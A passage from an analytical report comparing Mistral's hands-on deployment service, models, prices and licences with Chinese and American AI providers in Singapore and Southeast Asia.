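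A more modest version of Janiewicz's argument, that a model is only one part of the work, has better support. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 65 experts in 2024 and traced most failures to organisational causes, according to *The Deployment Wall*. The same paper summarises a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures as showing that integration and maintenance account for most of the cost of company AI. But *EnterpriseVal* cites a survey of 306 people who run agents in production, which found that reliability was the main obstacle. Engineers can reduce that problem with tests and limits on what an agent may do, though a better model also helps.

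Employees may also make little use of a system once it is in production. *Adoption Telemetry* cites workplace monitoring in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. An engineer who sits with employees might notice that a tool is awkward to use and fix it. This is a plausible advantage of forward deployment, but none of these studies measured it.

Mistral's customers report good results. CMA CGM says each new process it automates in Studio is ready for production in weeks instead of months. ASML identifies certain errors 70% faster, and Cisco cut the time needed to prepare renewal proposals by 20%. But Mistral chose which successes to publish, and ASML is one of its largest investors. To judge the support fairly, we would need to know how many projects Mistral started and what share were still in use a year later.

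### The cost, and who can leave

Mistral quotes prices for its Embedded AI Lab only on request. As a rough estimate, if a customer needs four people for a year and each costs Mistral $250,000, including salary, travel and overheads, the team would cost $1 million. At the token prices quoted earlier, the Indonesian bank's ten thousand questions a day would cost about $20,000 a year. The engineers may be well worth it for a large bank that saves several million dollars, but a small bank could hardly justify paying 50 times as much for help as for the model.

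Hands-on support requires the supplier to keep hiring. NCS, the Singtel subsidiary that works with Mistral, plans to triple its embedded AI engineers to more than 300, according to CNA's *NCS opens AI Mission Centre in Ang Mo Kio* (2026). Mistral itself probably has fewer than 70 engineers and scientists in all of Asia-Pacific. If every project needed eight people, as Phoenix did, Mistral's regional staff could handle at most eight projects at a time, though some of the Phoenix team may have worked part-time or from Europe.

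Mistral can serve more customers with the same staff by reusing work and leaving more of it to others. Developers can now use a coding agent to build a system on their own computers and send it to Studio with one command. CMA CGM expects its own teams and partners to do more of the building with the new version of Studio. But this weakens the case for hands-on support, because a customer that needs less help from Mistral's engineers may also find it easier to use a Chinese model.

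Customers have the opposite worry, that they won't manage once the engineers leave. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said in Mad Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (2026) that customers control the deployed software and own the changes Mistral makes to their models. That protects a customer if Mistral raises its prices or closes. But the customer still needs people who can retrain the model when a better base model appears, and a company with dozens of workflows in Studio would have to rebuild many of them to move elsewhere.

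HTX is in a strong position here, with 19 of its own people on the Phoenix team and the training cluster on its premises. A mid-sized bank with two or three AI specialists would learn much less from a project, and might have to call Mistral back whenever something important changed.

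## Do Chinese providers lack hands-on support?

Janiewicz's claim that Chinese offers usually lack a component doesn't fit Alibaba well, because Alibaba sells models, cloud services and technical help in Southeast Asia. It fits DeepSeek and Moonshot better, which mainly publish weights and sell access by the token. But customers don't have to get everything from the company that made the model. NCS, the Singaporean technology services firm that works with Mistral, also builds products on Qwen.

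### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud has had its international headquarters in Singapore since 2015, eight years before Mistral was founded. To mark the tenth anniversary, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced new data centres in Malaysia and the Philippines. In June 2026 it opened a cloud region, a group of linked data centres, in Johor, Malaysia. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) reports that the first two sites there strengthened its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia and let it serve demand that spills over from Singapore. By November a third Johor site had brought its total in Malaysia to six data centres, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

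These data centres are part of what Janiewicz calls the technology underneath, where Alibaba is well ahead of Mistral. Mistral's hosted service doesn't yet run in Southeast Asia and will depend on Singtel's machines when it does. A bank with strict rules on data location would still have to check which Qwen models Alibaba runs in each country.

For the technology above, Alibaba has Model Studio, where companies build applications on hosted models. Alibaba Cloud also offers Qwen Cloud, a newer platform that carries Qwen and other developers' models, with a website for people and separate access for agents. In September 2026, it added Smart Studio, which lets a company sell access to models under its own brand, and Smart Fusion, which chooses among several models during a task. Alibaba estimates that Smart Fusion can halve spending on tokens (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). A telecoms company in Thailand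 or the Philippines could use Smart Studio to start its own hosted service without training a model.

Some customers in the region already use these tools for everyday work. Staff at Lion Parcel, an Indonesian delivery company, used to copy data from documents by hand. The company now uses Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that reads images, through Model Studio, and its head of IT says this has improved accuracy and saved time and money in the finance department. Loomi, a Malaysian entertainment company, has built Alibaba's image and video models into its own production software. Loomi and Alibaba have also run workshops for more than 100 local content creators.

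Alibaba chose both examples for a press release, just as Mistral picks its own success stories. They still show that a company in Southeast Asia can get a system into production with a Chinese supplier. But reading documents is a standard task, and Lion Parcel's system probably needed much less custom work than the home affairs ministry's Phoenix model.

There is less evidence on engineers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave AI Singapore technical support with the post-training of a SEA-LION model. For ordinary companies, Alibaba launched an AI Global Competency Center in Singapore in July 2025, which aims to support 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers. Fintech News Singapore reports that the centre offers token credits, curated datasets and help with deployment, and that Alibaba plans to develop systems jointly with more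 than 1,000 companies.

Those targets are worldwide, and CDO Magazine's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Global AI Innovation Hub in Singapore* (2025) describes the centre as a "virtual innovation hub". To give each of the 1,000 companies one full-time engineer, Alibaba would need at least 14 times as many people as Mistral has engineers and scientists in Asia-Pacific. Most of the companies will probably get credits, advice and some shared development work, though a few large ones may get a dedicated team.

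Alibaba also aims to train 100,000 AI professionals a year with more than 120 institutions worldwide, and it has a programme for small firms and students in Singapore. Training on that scale could eventually ease the shortage of skilled people, but it wouldn't help a bank that needs someone next month to connect a model to its software.

### Huawei and ByteDance

Ho names both Huawei and Alibaba as Chinese companies pushing into Singapore's AI market. Huawei Cloud runs data centres in Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia and sells ModelArts, a platform for training and running models. In 2025 Huawei published the weights of some of its Pangu models. It also designs its own AI chips, which helps customers who have trouble getting American ones.

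Some of Huawei's customers in Indonesia deal with a local reseller, so the help they get depends on the reseller's staff. One reseller, Paratekno, has found little interest in AI models among its clients. Huawei may have many cloud customers in the region whom it has never helped with a language model.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was advertising for forward-deployed engineers in Singapore in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *The hottest new AI job*, found at least 35 openings for the role on job portals and company websites, at employers including ByteDance, Google, Singtel and Mistral. A vacancy doesn't show which customers, if any, the engineer will serve, and Singtel's engineers in the same role had so far built tools only for Singtel itself. Still, at least one large Chinese company was recruiting for the work that Janiewicz finds missing.

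Chen Jing, an analyst, told the Global Times that Chinese cloud companies used to serve mainly Chinese businesses abroad and now compete for local customers. The state-run newspaper has reason to present the industry's expansion as a success, but Alibaba's customers in Indonesia and Malaysia fit Chen's description. Ma (2026), in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, also reports that Alibaba wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. A company spending that much on capacity has a strong incentive to help customers use it.

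### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Z.ai is known for its open GLM models but has earned most of its money from installing models for customers. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of its revenue came from systems on customers' premises, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Most of that revenue came from China.

Z.ai has also sought work from foreign governments. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that the company, then called Zhipu, had offices in Singapore and Malaysia and was offering AI infrastructure to governments and state-owned firms abroad. OpenAI is a competitor and was warning about Chinese influence, so it had reason to make Z.ai look formidable. If the description is accurate, Z.ai's offer to governments closely resembles Mistral's. But Z.ai is much smaller than Alibaba and probably hasn't had many engineers to spare for Southeast Asia.

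DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights and sell access to hosted versions through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The customer still has to write that software, connect it to the right documents and decide who may see what.

Skilled customers can deploy Chinese models without hands-on support. OCBC runs DeepSeek's model in its internal tools, and the company behind Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to build a coding agent. DeepSeek may have helped Zetrix with its NurAI chatbot, though it isn't clear how much.

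| Provider | Models | Tools and computers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen, open and closed | Model Studio, Qwen Cloud, data centres in the region | Helped AI Singapore; offers companies deployment support |
| Huawei Cloud | Pangu, partly open | ModelArts, own chips, data centres in the region | Partly through local resellers |
| ByteDance | Mostly closed | Own cloud business | Hiring forward-deployed engineers in Singapore |
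| Z.ai | GLM, open | Hosted service, or installation on the customer's premises | Installation work, mostly in China |
| DeepSeek | V4 and others, open | Hosted service | Usually the customer's own or a partner's |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi, open | Hosted service | Usually the customer's own or a partner's |

Janiewicz could still be right about most of the companies she meets. Qwen is by far the most downloaded Chinese model family, and anyone can download it without dealing with Alibaba. Companies that do so get only the model, though Alibaba would also sell them support. Her claim is therefore more convincing about the support many users of Chinese models have than about the support they could buy.

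Mistral is itself reducing the gap for one Chinese developer by hosting Z.ai's GLM models, so customers can already run a Chinese model on Mistral's computers.

### Local firms and the customer's own staff

Much of the work of turning a downloaded model into a working system, such as setting access rules and testing answers, depends little on who made the model. A local firm may do this work better than a foreign model developer, especially if it already maintains the customer's other software.

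NCS is the clearest example, since it works with both Qwen and Mistral models. It plans a team of embedded AI engineers about twice as large as the engineering and science staff Mistral would have in all of Asia-Pacific after its own planned expansion. Mistral's partnership with NCS also shows that Mistral doesn't think its own staff have to do all the integration.

Temus, a digital services firm backed by the state investment company Temasek, set up a unit in May 2026 to help clients move from AI experiments to production. It is hiring and training 50 AI specialists for this, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB). Its early projects include an agent that assists an investment company and a system that manages sales leads for a telecoms provider. Clients of such a firm can use its services without committing to one developer's models.

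Databricks, an American data-platform company, employed about 30 forward-deployed engineers in Singapore by June and planned to add more than 30 during the year. That team was similar in number to Mistral's Singapore office, which had around 40 people across all roles in May. Databricks' customers can run open-weight models from several developers on its platform.

Singtel may become another supplier. Its forward-deployed engineers have automated tasks in its human resources and marketing departments, and the company told Lee that it saw opportunities to support business customers too. This might help Mistral, because Singtel is one of its main partners in Singapore. But Singtel's engineers could build such tools with Qwen if a customer preferred.

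A customer can also hire its own engineers. A mid-career forward-deployed engineer in Singapore earns at least S$120,000 a year, about $94,000, according to David Blasco of the recruitment agency Randstad. At that salary, two would cost less than $200,000 a year, compared with a rough estimate of $1 million for a four-person team from Mistral. This comparison makes hiring look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out overheads and compares two people with four. The best candidates also cost much more. Databricks advertised a post at S$20,700 or more a month, or nearly S$250,000 a year.

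Hiring specialists makes sense for a company with a steady flow of projects. Lee reports that forward-deployed engineers' projects take six weeks to six months, depending on complexity. A company that needs only one system might have little for two permanent specialists to do once it works, apart from keeping it up to date, so it would probably do better to pay an integrator, or Mistral, for a few months.

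### Changes that need the model's maker

Mistral can reply that integrators only build around a model, while its scientists can change the model itself. Geoff Soon made a version of this argument when he said engineers at other technology firms typically only fine-tune models.

AI Singapore's work is strong evidence against a broad version of the argument. Its team didn't make Qwen, Gemma or Nemotron, but it retrained all three for the region's languages and improved Nemotron a great deal. Open weights let any team with the skills and computers make such deep changes. However, Alibaba and Google gave AI Singapore some help, and few companies have a team like that, so the example is better evidence of what outsiders can do than of what a typical bank could manage.

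The maker still has some advantages. It has the original training data and may have unpublished models, such as the one Phoenix started from. It also knows what went wrong in earlier training runs, which is why DSO, the defence research organisation, wanted Mistral's help in building a mixture of experts. A team with only the published weights has to work out much of this by trial and error.

Those advantages matter most to customers who want a new or heavily retrained model. For a simpler job like the Indonesian bank's branch system, the model maker's scientists would add little that a competent integrator couldn't. Mistral's hands-on service is therefore hardest to replace for customers like DSO and HTX, which are the kind it has found in Singapore so far.

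### American companies selling the same service

Janiewicz compares Mistral with Chinese suppliers, but American suppliers may be tougher competition in hands-on support. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) describes a race among AI companies to hire people who can put models to use in businesses. The race is already well under way in Singapore, where more than 40 AI companies opened or enlarged offices in 2026, according to *Singapore Emerges As Asia’s AI Hub As Anthropic And Mistral Expand Operations* (Faridi, 2026).

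OpenAI has the largest announced plans. It opened its Asia headquarters in Singapore in late 2024, and in May 2026 it agreed with the government to set up an Applied AI Lab, its first outside the United States. It committed more than S$300 million (about $235 million) but gave no timeframe. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information says the lab's staff of specialists and forward-deployed engineers should grow to over 200 within a few years. They will work on public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. OpenAI will also run a bootcamp to train mid-career software engineers as forward-deployed engineers.

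Mistral also aims to have 200 employees, but its target includes all staff across Asia-Pacific, while OpenAI's includes only technical staff in Singapore. Mistral expects to reach its target sooner, by 2027, so the two teams could be similar in size for a while.

OpenAI also has a route into the rest of the region. In June 2026 it signed a partnership with Sea, the Singaporean company that owns the Shopee shopping platform, to bring OpenAI's technology into Shopee and encourage small businesses to use it, according to Xinhua's *Singapore-based Sea Ltd. expands AI partnership with OpenAI across Southeast Asia, Brazil* (2026). Mistral hopes Singtel's operators in other countries will give it a similar route.

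Even OpenAI struggles to meet demand. Thomas Jeng, who runs its work with start-ups in Asia-Pacific, had a team of just over ten people in July and spent much of each day deciding whom to help first. *OpenAI grapples with surging startup demand in Apac* (Cher, 2026) reports that Jeng returned from a week away to 800 emails. Smaller customers who can't get OpenAI's attention are an opening for Mistral, but also for Temus, NCS and any other company with engineers available.

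Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October 2026 and gave no headcount. It already had large users there. More than 1,500 engineers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, use its programming tool Claude Code, and the bank DBS and the sovereign wealth fund GIC are introducing its models, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery company, says a sales assistant built on Claude saves about 40,000 hours a quarter, roughly the working time of 75 to 80 full-time employees.

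Anthropic's regional head, Dale Finlay, describes the job much as Janiewicz does. Once customers trust the technology, he said, "the real work is embedding AI into how the business actually operates" (company announcement, quoted in Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*). Marketing-Interactive reported that Anthropic was also setting up its first Singapore-based product support team, for users and business customers across the region. Product support usually means answering questions and fixing faults, which is less involved than building a system with the customer.

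Google has had forward-deployed engineers in Singapore for about two years. One of them, Yap Wei Yih, has worked on safety controls for a commercial bank's AI products and on customer service agents. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, has opened a lab there and says it will work directly with government, businesses and universities. So Mistral isn't the only developer in Singapore that can offer customers both engineers and model scientists.

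More specialised companies compete for parts of the same work. Cognition, which makes an AI agent that writes software, runs its Asia-Pacific business from Singapore and was also hiring forward-deployed engineers in June. In May, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a research laboratory that will focus on robots and autonomous vehicles, which overlaps with one of the three fields of Mistral's science hub.

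All these companies hire from the same pool of engineers. Randstad counted more than 400 listings for forward-deployed engineers on Singapore's job portals in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. Competition for staff will make it more expensive for Mistral to grow, and Mistral could lose people it has just trained.

Mistral can still hand over the weights of the model its engineers have been working on, which OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't do. This may not matter to a retailer that only wants a good sales assistant, but it is a large part of the reason for DSO to work with Mistral, because DSO wants to learn to build models without an outside supplier.

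## How do Mistral's models compare with Chinese ones on ability, price and licence?

Mistral's best model, Mistral Large 4, is about level with the leading Chinese open-weight models at programming but behind them in independent tests of general ability. It costs less than half as much per token as Alibaba's flagship, but two to four times as much as DeepSeek's current model. Its licence suits a bank or a factory, but a company that wants to sell access to the model needs Mistral's permission. Several Chinese models have no such condition.

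### Mistral Large 4 and the chips it needs

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to developers on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI*, 2026) but released them on 29 October, after about three more weeks of training. The model reads text and images and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

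Large 4 is a mixture of experts, the design that DSO wanted Mistral's help with. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters. For each token, a router picks 4 of 128 experts, and one further expert works on every token, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Sources give the number of parameters active for each token as either 49 billion or 52 billion, because the higher figure includes the layers that turn text into numbers at the start and back into text at the end.

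Large 4 is fast for its size. A model does roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 needs about 100 billion per token, while an ordinary model of the same size would need 2 trillion.

All the experts still have to fit in memory. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the standard version of the model needs eight Nvidia B300 chips and a compressed version needs four GB300s. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, running eight chips continuously would cost about $29,000 a month, excluding staff.

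DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to DeepSeek (2026). It needs about half as much memory as Large 4 and much less computation, which probably explains a good part of its low price.

### The coding tests Mistral chose

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and compares it mainly with three Chinese models, using two benchmarks and human graders. FrontierCode tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that a programmer would do by typing commands. The graders, at the data company Surge, compared two answers without knowing which model wrote each.

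| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Share of prompts where graders preferred Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17.8% | 40% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 17.3% | 21% | 64% |

Large 4 leads both tests, but by less than half a point in one and one point in the other. On a combined index of coding agents it scored 48%, which Mistral itself describes as effectively tied with GLM-5.3. The graders' preference for Large 4 over GLM and Kimi looks more reliable, but its lead over DeepSeek may be within the margin of error. With 200 comparisons, for example, that margin would be about 7 points either way. Against Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, graders preferred Large 4 only 22% of the time.

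Mistral's best result is probably its efficiency. Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 on the combined index with 47% fewer tokens per task, so a customer paying by the token would be billed for about half as many.

V4.1 Flash is a fair rival for Mistral's trillion-parameter flagship because it was DeepSeek's best model, even though DeepSeek calls it the smallest in its new family. DeepSeek was phasing out its older and larger V4 Pro because Flash did better in tests. DeepSeek plans a larger V4.1 Pro, and if that improves on Flash by much, Mistral will lose its narrow lead over DeepSeek.

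The other two comparisons are already out of date. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which Mistral itself sells. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Cornelißen reported that Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 4 November. If it did, Mistral led the open models on that test for less than a week.

Mistral's coding charts don't include any Qwen models, although Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Max, a very large open-weight model, in August. A comparison with Qwen would have been the most useful one for a company in Southeast Asia, because Qwen is the Chinese model it is most likely to have tried.

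Mistral's own chart doesn't support its claim that Large 4 leads open models in defensive cybersecurity, a strength that would interest its customers in Singapore's security agencies. Large 4 scores 51% on an index of finding and repairing software flaws, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Large 4 got the highest score of any model on one test within that index, at 82%, though Maier points out that several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so the result partly measures willingness to do it.

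### Independent rankings

The broadest independent comparison is the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, scientific reasoning and knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the index, and its *Mistral* page lists Large 4 at 26 points. Of the models listed below, the two with the highest scores are closed and the rest are open.

| Model | Maker | Score |
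|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 25 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 4 |

In early November, Large 4 ranked tenth of the 23 models in that comparison, according to Maier. In the description published with the weights, Mistral itself calls Large 4 the best open-weight model from the West but places it behind the leading Chinese ones. Large 4 was still a big step for Mistral, whose next-best model scores 5.

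The most worrying entry for Mistral is the one directly below Large 4, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, published on 4 December 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Large 4, and only 3 billion are active for each token. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the model can run in 18 gigabytes of memory. A good laptop or a single graphics card can provide that much, while Large 4 needs a rack of chips that few firms in the region own.

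The comparison somewhat favours the small Qwen model. It scored 25 points at its highest reasoning effort, where it writes many tokens before answering, and a copy compressed to fit in 18 gigabytes would probably do a little worse. Even so, Mistral has no model of that size with a similar score. Most open-model downloads are of small models, and AI Singapore has designed several SEA-LION versions for laptops and single chips. A team building for such hardware would have to choose between Qwen4-35B-A3B and a Mistral model that scores about 20 points lower.

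A model with a low score on the index can still be useful for simpler work. The index is full of long, difficult tasks, while the Indonesian bank's branch system mostly has to find the right rule in a page of the manual and put it in plain words. Mistral Small 4 costs about 4 cents per task on the index and finishes in less than two minutes, while Large 4 takes 15 minutes. For easy, frequent questions, the bank might well prefer Small 4 to either flagship, though it would want to try a small Qwen model too.

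### Which Qwen models are open

Alibaba released its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for each token. In Alibaba's own tests it is among the best at programming, but its results are uneven. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that it scored 75.7 on one test of software engineering, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, ahead of Large 4's 41 but well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 tests Alibaba published.

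Alibaba had already kept several recent Qwen flagships closed, although Stan presents the closed weights as a break with earlier ones. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max, from earlier in 2026, as closed "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025". Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first of the Max line with open weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba now usually sells access to its largest model and gives away smaller ones, and it has promised more small Qwen4 models.

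A customer that wants to run a very large Qwen model itself can still download Qwen3.8-Max. It has 2.4 trillion parameters too, so it needs more than twice as much memory as Large 4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are also open, so customers can download several large Chinese models even without Alibaba's newest.

### Southeast Asian languages

Most of these scores are weak evidence of how well a model answers a Thai farmer or an Indonesian bank clerk. The coding tests don't measure this at all, and a model's general ability can be a poor guide to how well it handles the region's languages. One large Qwen model, for example, scored poorly in Tamil on SEA-HELM in early 2025.

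Mistral describes Large 4 as fluent in more than 160 languages, and Alibaba lists 119 for Qwen3. Neither count measures how well the model handles each language.

Phoenix, the model that Mistral built with HTX, is a better clue. It was slightly ahead of a similar-sized Qwen model in Malay and Tamil, but only after heavy extra training in regional languages, while the Qwen model was unmodified. This suggests that a Mistral model can catch up in these languages with enough extra training, which supports Mistral's argument for its hands-on support more than its argument for the model. Large 4 is newer and much larger than Phoenix's base model, so it may be better at these languages before any extra training.

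Anyone choosing between a Mistral model and a Chinese one would learn more from testing both on a few hundred of their own questions, written by native speakers, than from any ranking here. The test takes a week or two. It should also count the tokens each model uses, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per sentence if it uses many tokens.

### What a month of use costs

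Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. The model's list prices were almost twice as high at its preview. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), a French trade report published that day, named running costs as the model's biggest weakness.

A company that sends a billion input tokens a month and gets 200 million output tokens back would use slightly more input than the Indonesian bank would need for its ten thousand questions a day, and about twice the output. With Large 4, it would pay $700 a month for input, at $0.70 per million tokens, and $420 for output, at $2.10 per million, or $1,120 in all. The table shows the monthly cost of the same usage with other models at their makers' list prices, except for GLM-5.4, which is at Mistral's price.

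| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash | $0.15 | $0.47 | $244 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $540 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | $1,120 |
| GLM-5.4, from Mistral | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,280 |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $4.50 | $2,400 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 | $6.00 | $3,200 |

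The DeepSeek prices come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026), the Qwen3.8-Max price from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and the Qwen3.8 Flash price from *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* also lists a yuan price for Qwen4-Max in Singapore. It equals the dollar price at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, so customers there don't seem to pay extra.

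Chinese models are therefore not always cheaper than Mistral's. Large 4 costs less than half as much as Qwen4-Max, and half as much as the Chinese model that Mistral sells alongside it. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Large 4 and scores higher on the Intelligence Index.

Customers in Southeast Asia might not get DeepSeek's lowest price. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which predates the September price cut, lists peak hours of 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, Singapore time. If those hours still apply, a company whose system serves office staff would pay the peak rate for almost all of the working day. The company could also buy the same model from another provider. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 providers selling it in October, one of which charged $0.045 for input and $0.30 for output. At those rates, the monthly bill would be $105.

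Discounts can lower these bills a lot. If 80% of the input is text the service has stored from earlier requests, such as manual pages, the bill falls to $616 for Large 4 and about $305 for DeepSeek at peak prices. Mistral also takes 50% off work that can wait, such as summarising a day's calls overnight.

Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its index cost $2.06 with Large 4. Cornelißen gives $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so DeepSeek costs about a third as much as Large 4 by this measure too. Setting Large 4 to medium effort lowers its cost to $1.41 per task and its score from 26 to 23.

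For the company in the example, Large 4 costs $580 a month more than DeepSeek at peak rates, or about $7,000 a year. A mid-career forward-deployed engineer in Singapore earns at least $94,000 a year, so $580 buys roughly a day and a half of that engineer's time. If choosing Mistral saves the company two days of engineering a month, the saving covers the model's higher price. This supports Marjorie Janiewicz's view that the model is only one part of the cost. A team from Mistral, at roughly $1 million a year, would cost more than 140 times what the company saves by using DeepSeek. Whether the company needs the team should therefore matter far more to the decision than token prices.

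The cost difference matters more with heavy use. At around 14 times the volume in the example, the yearly difference equals that engineer's salary, and at 100 times it would pay for seven such engineers. A large bank or online shop that runs agents all day could reach those volumes. It could then use DeepSeek's model and spend the savings on its own staff to build around it, the opposite of what Mistral hopes customers will do.

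Self-hosting Large 4 makes little financial sense at the smaller volume, because renting eight chips at the price assumed earlier would cost about 26 times as much as Mistral's hosted service. A company would self-host the model because it can't send its data outside or because it has enough work to keep the chips busy. By contrast, a small firm may already own a computer that can run Qwen4-35B-A3B.

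### What each licence allows

Mistral released its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025 under Apache 2.0 (Mistral, 2025). This standard licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, or sell access to it, as long as they pass on the licence text and notices. Mistral has since stopped recommending Large 3 for new projects on its own service, but anyone who has the weights can keep using them.

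Mistral wrote a stricter licence for Large 4, a modified version of the MIT licence, which is another standard licence with very few conditions. Customers may still run the model, train it further, sell products that contain it and pass on the weights, all free of charge. The exception, which Cornelißen goes through clause by clause, covers businesses that offer a "Model as a Service", meaning that outsiders can reach the model over the internet and largely decide what goes into it. These businesses need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4.

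| Model | Licence | Can a hosting company sell access without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MIT | Yes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Only if its group's revenue is under $20 million |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | No; it can't get the weights |

钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* confirms the licence terms for the small Qwen model. Qwen3.8-Max has a custom licence, which a host would need to read closely before offering the model.

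The exception wouldn't affect the Indonesian bank. It could run Large 4 for its branches, retrain it on its manuals and even put it in an app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Cornelißen sees a grey area in products that let customers type whatever they like, because the licence doesn't specify how much control over the input is too much. A Vietnamese software firm that wants to sell a general-purpose assistant built on Large 4 would be wise to ask Mistral first.

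The difference between the licences is large for a regional hosting company. A data centre operator in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur can download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen4-35B-A3B and start selling access to it without telling anyone. To do the same with Large 4, it has to negotiate with Mistral, which sells its own hosted service and plans to run one on Singtel's machines. The restriction also covers a company whose affiliate runs such a hosting business. Many of the region's AI data centres belong to telecoms and infrastructure groups, so if one subsidiary sells model access, a sister company could need a licence before it puts Large 4 in a product. The restriction doesn't seem to cover an operator that only rents out machines on which customers install the model themselves.

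Mistral had an obvious reason to change its licence. Under Apache 2.0, it often earned nothing when other companies hosted its models, a problem Chinese developers also have. A host that gets a licence might even welcome the restriction because it would face few competitors, while the 31 sellers of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can compete on little except price and speed.

But the restriction may also slow the spread of Large 4 in Southeast Asia, where Mistral is starting from far behind. Fewer local hosts will offer the model, and regional developers have one more reason to build on something else. If AI Singapore made a SEA-LION version from Large 4, hosts would probably need Mistral's permission to offer that too. They wouldn't need permission to offer a version built on an Apache-licensed Qwen model.

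## Does Mistral give customers more control than a downloaded Chinese model?

Mistral mostly doesn't give more control to a customer that runs its own models. A bank that downloads Qwen can keep its data on its own machines and retrain the model as it likes, as it could with a Mistral model. Mistral has more to offer a customer that lacks the staff to run a model alone, or one that worries about what a Chinese developer trained into its model and how the US government might react to its use. But Mistral relies on American chips, and it is also a foreign supplier in Southeast Asia.

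### Four kinds of sovereignty

Mistral (2026) divides sovereign AI into control over data, intelligence, compute and operations. It gave this definition in September when announcing a partnership with Cloudera, an American company that helps large organisations store and analyse their data. *法國AI獨角獸Mistral插旗新加坡 設立亞太總部搶攻主權AI商機* (方, 2026) connects the same four kinds of control to Mistral's Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore.

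Control over data means the data stays within limits the customer sets. Control over intelligence means the customer can adapt an open-weight model and own the result. Mistral sums this up on its home page as "We make the models. You keep them." Control over compute means the customer chooses the machines and the country where it trains and runs its models.

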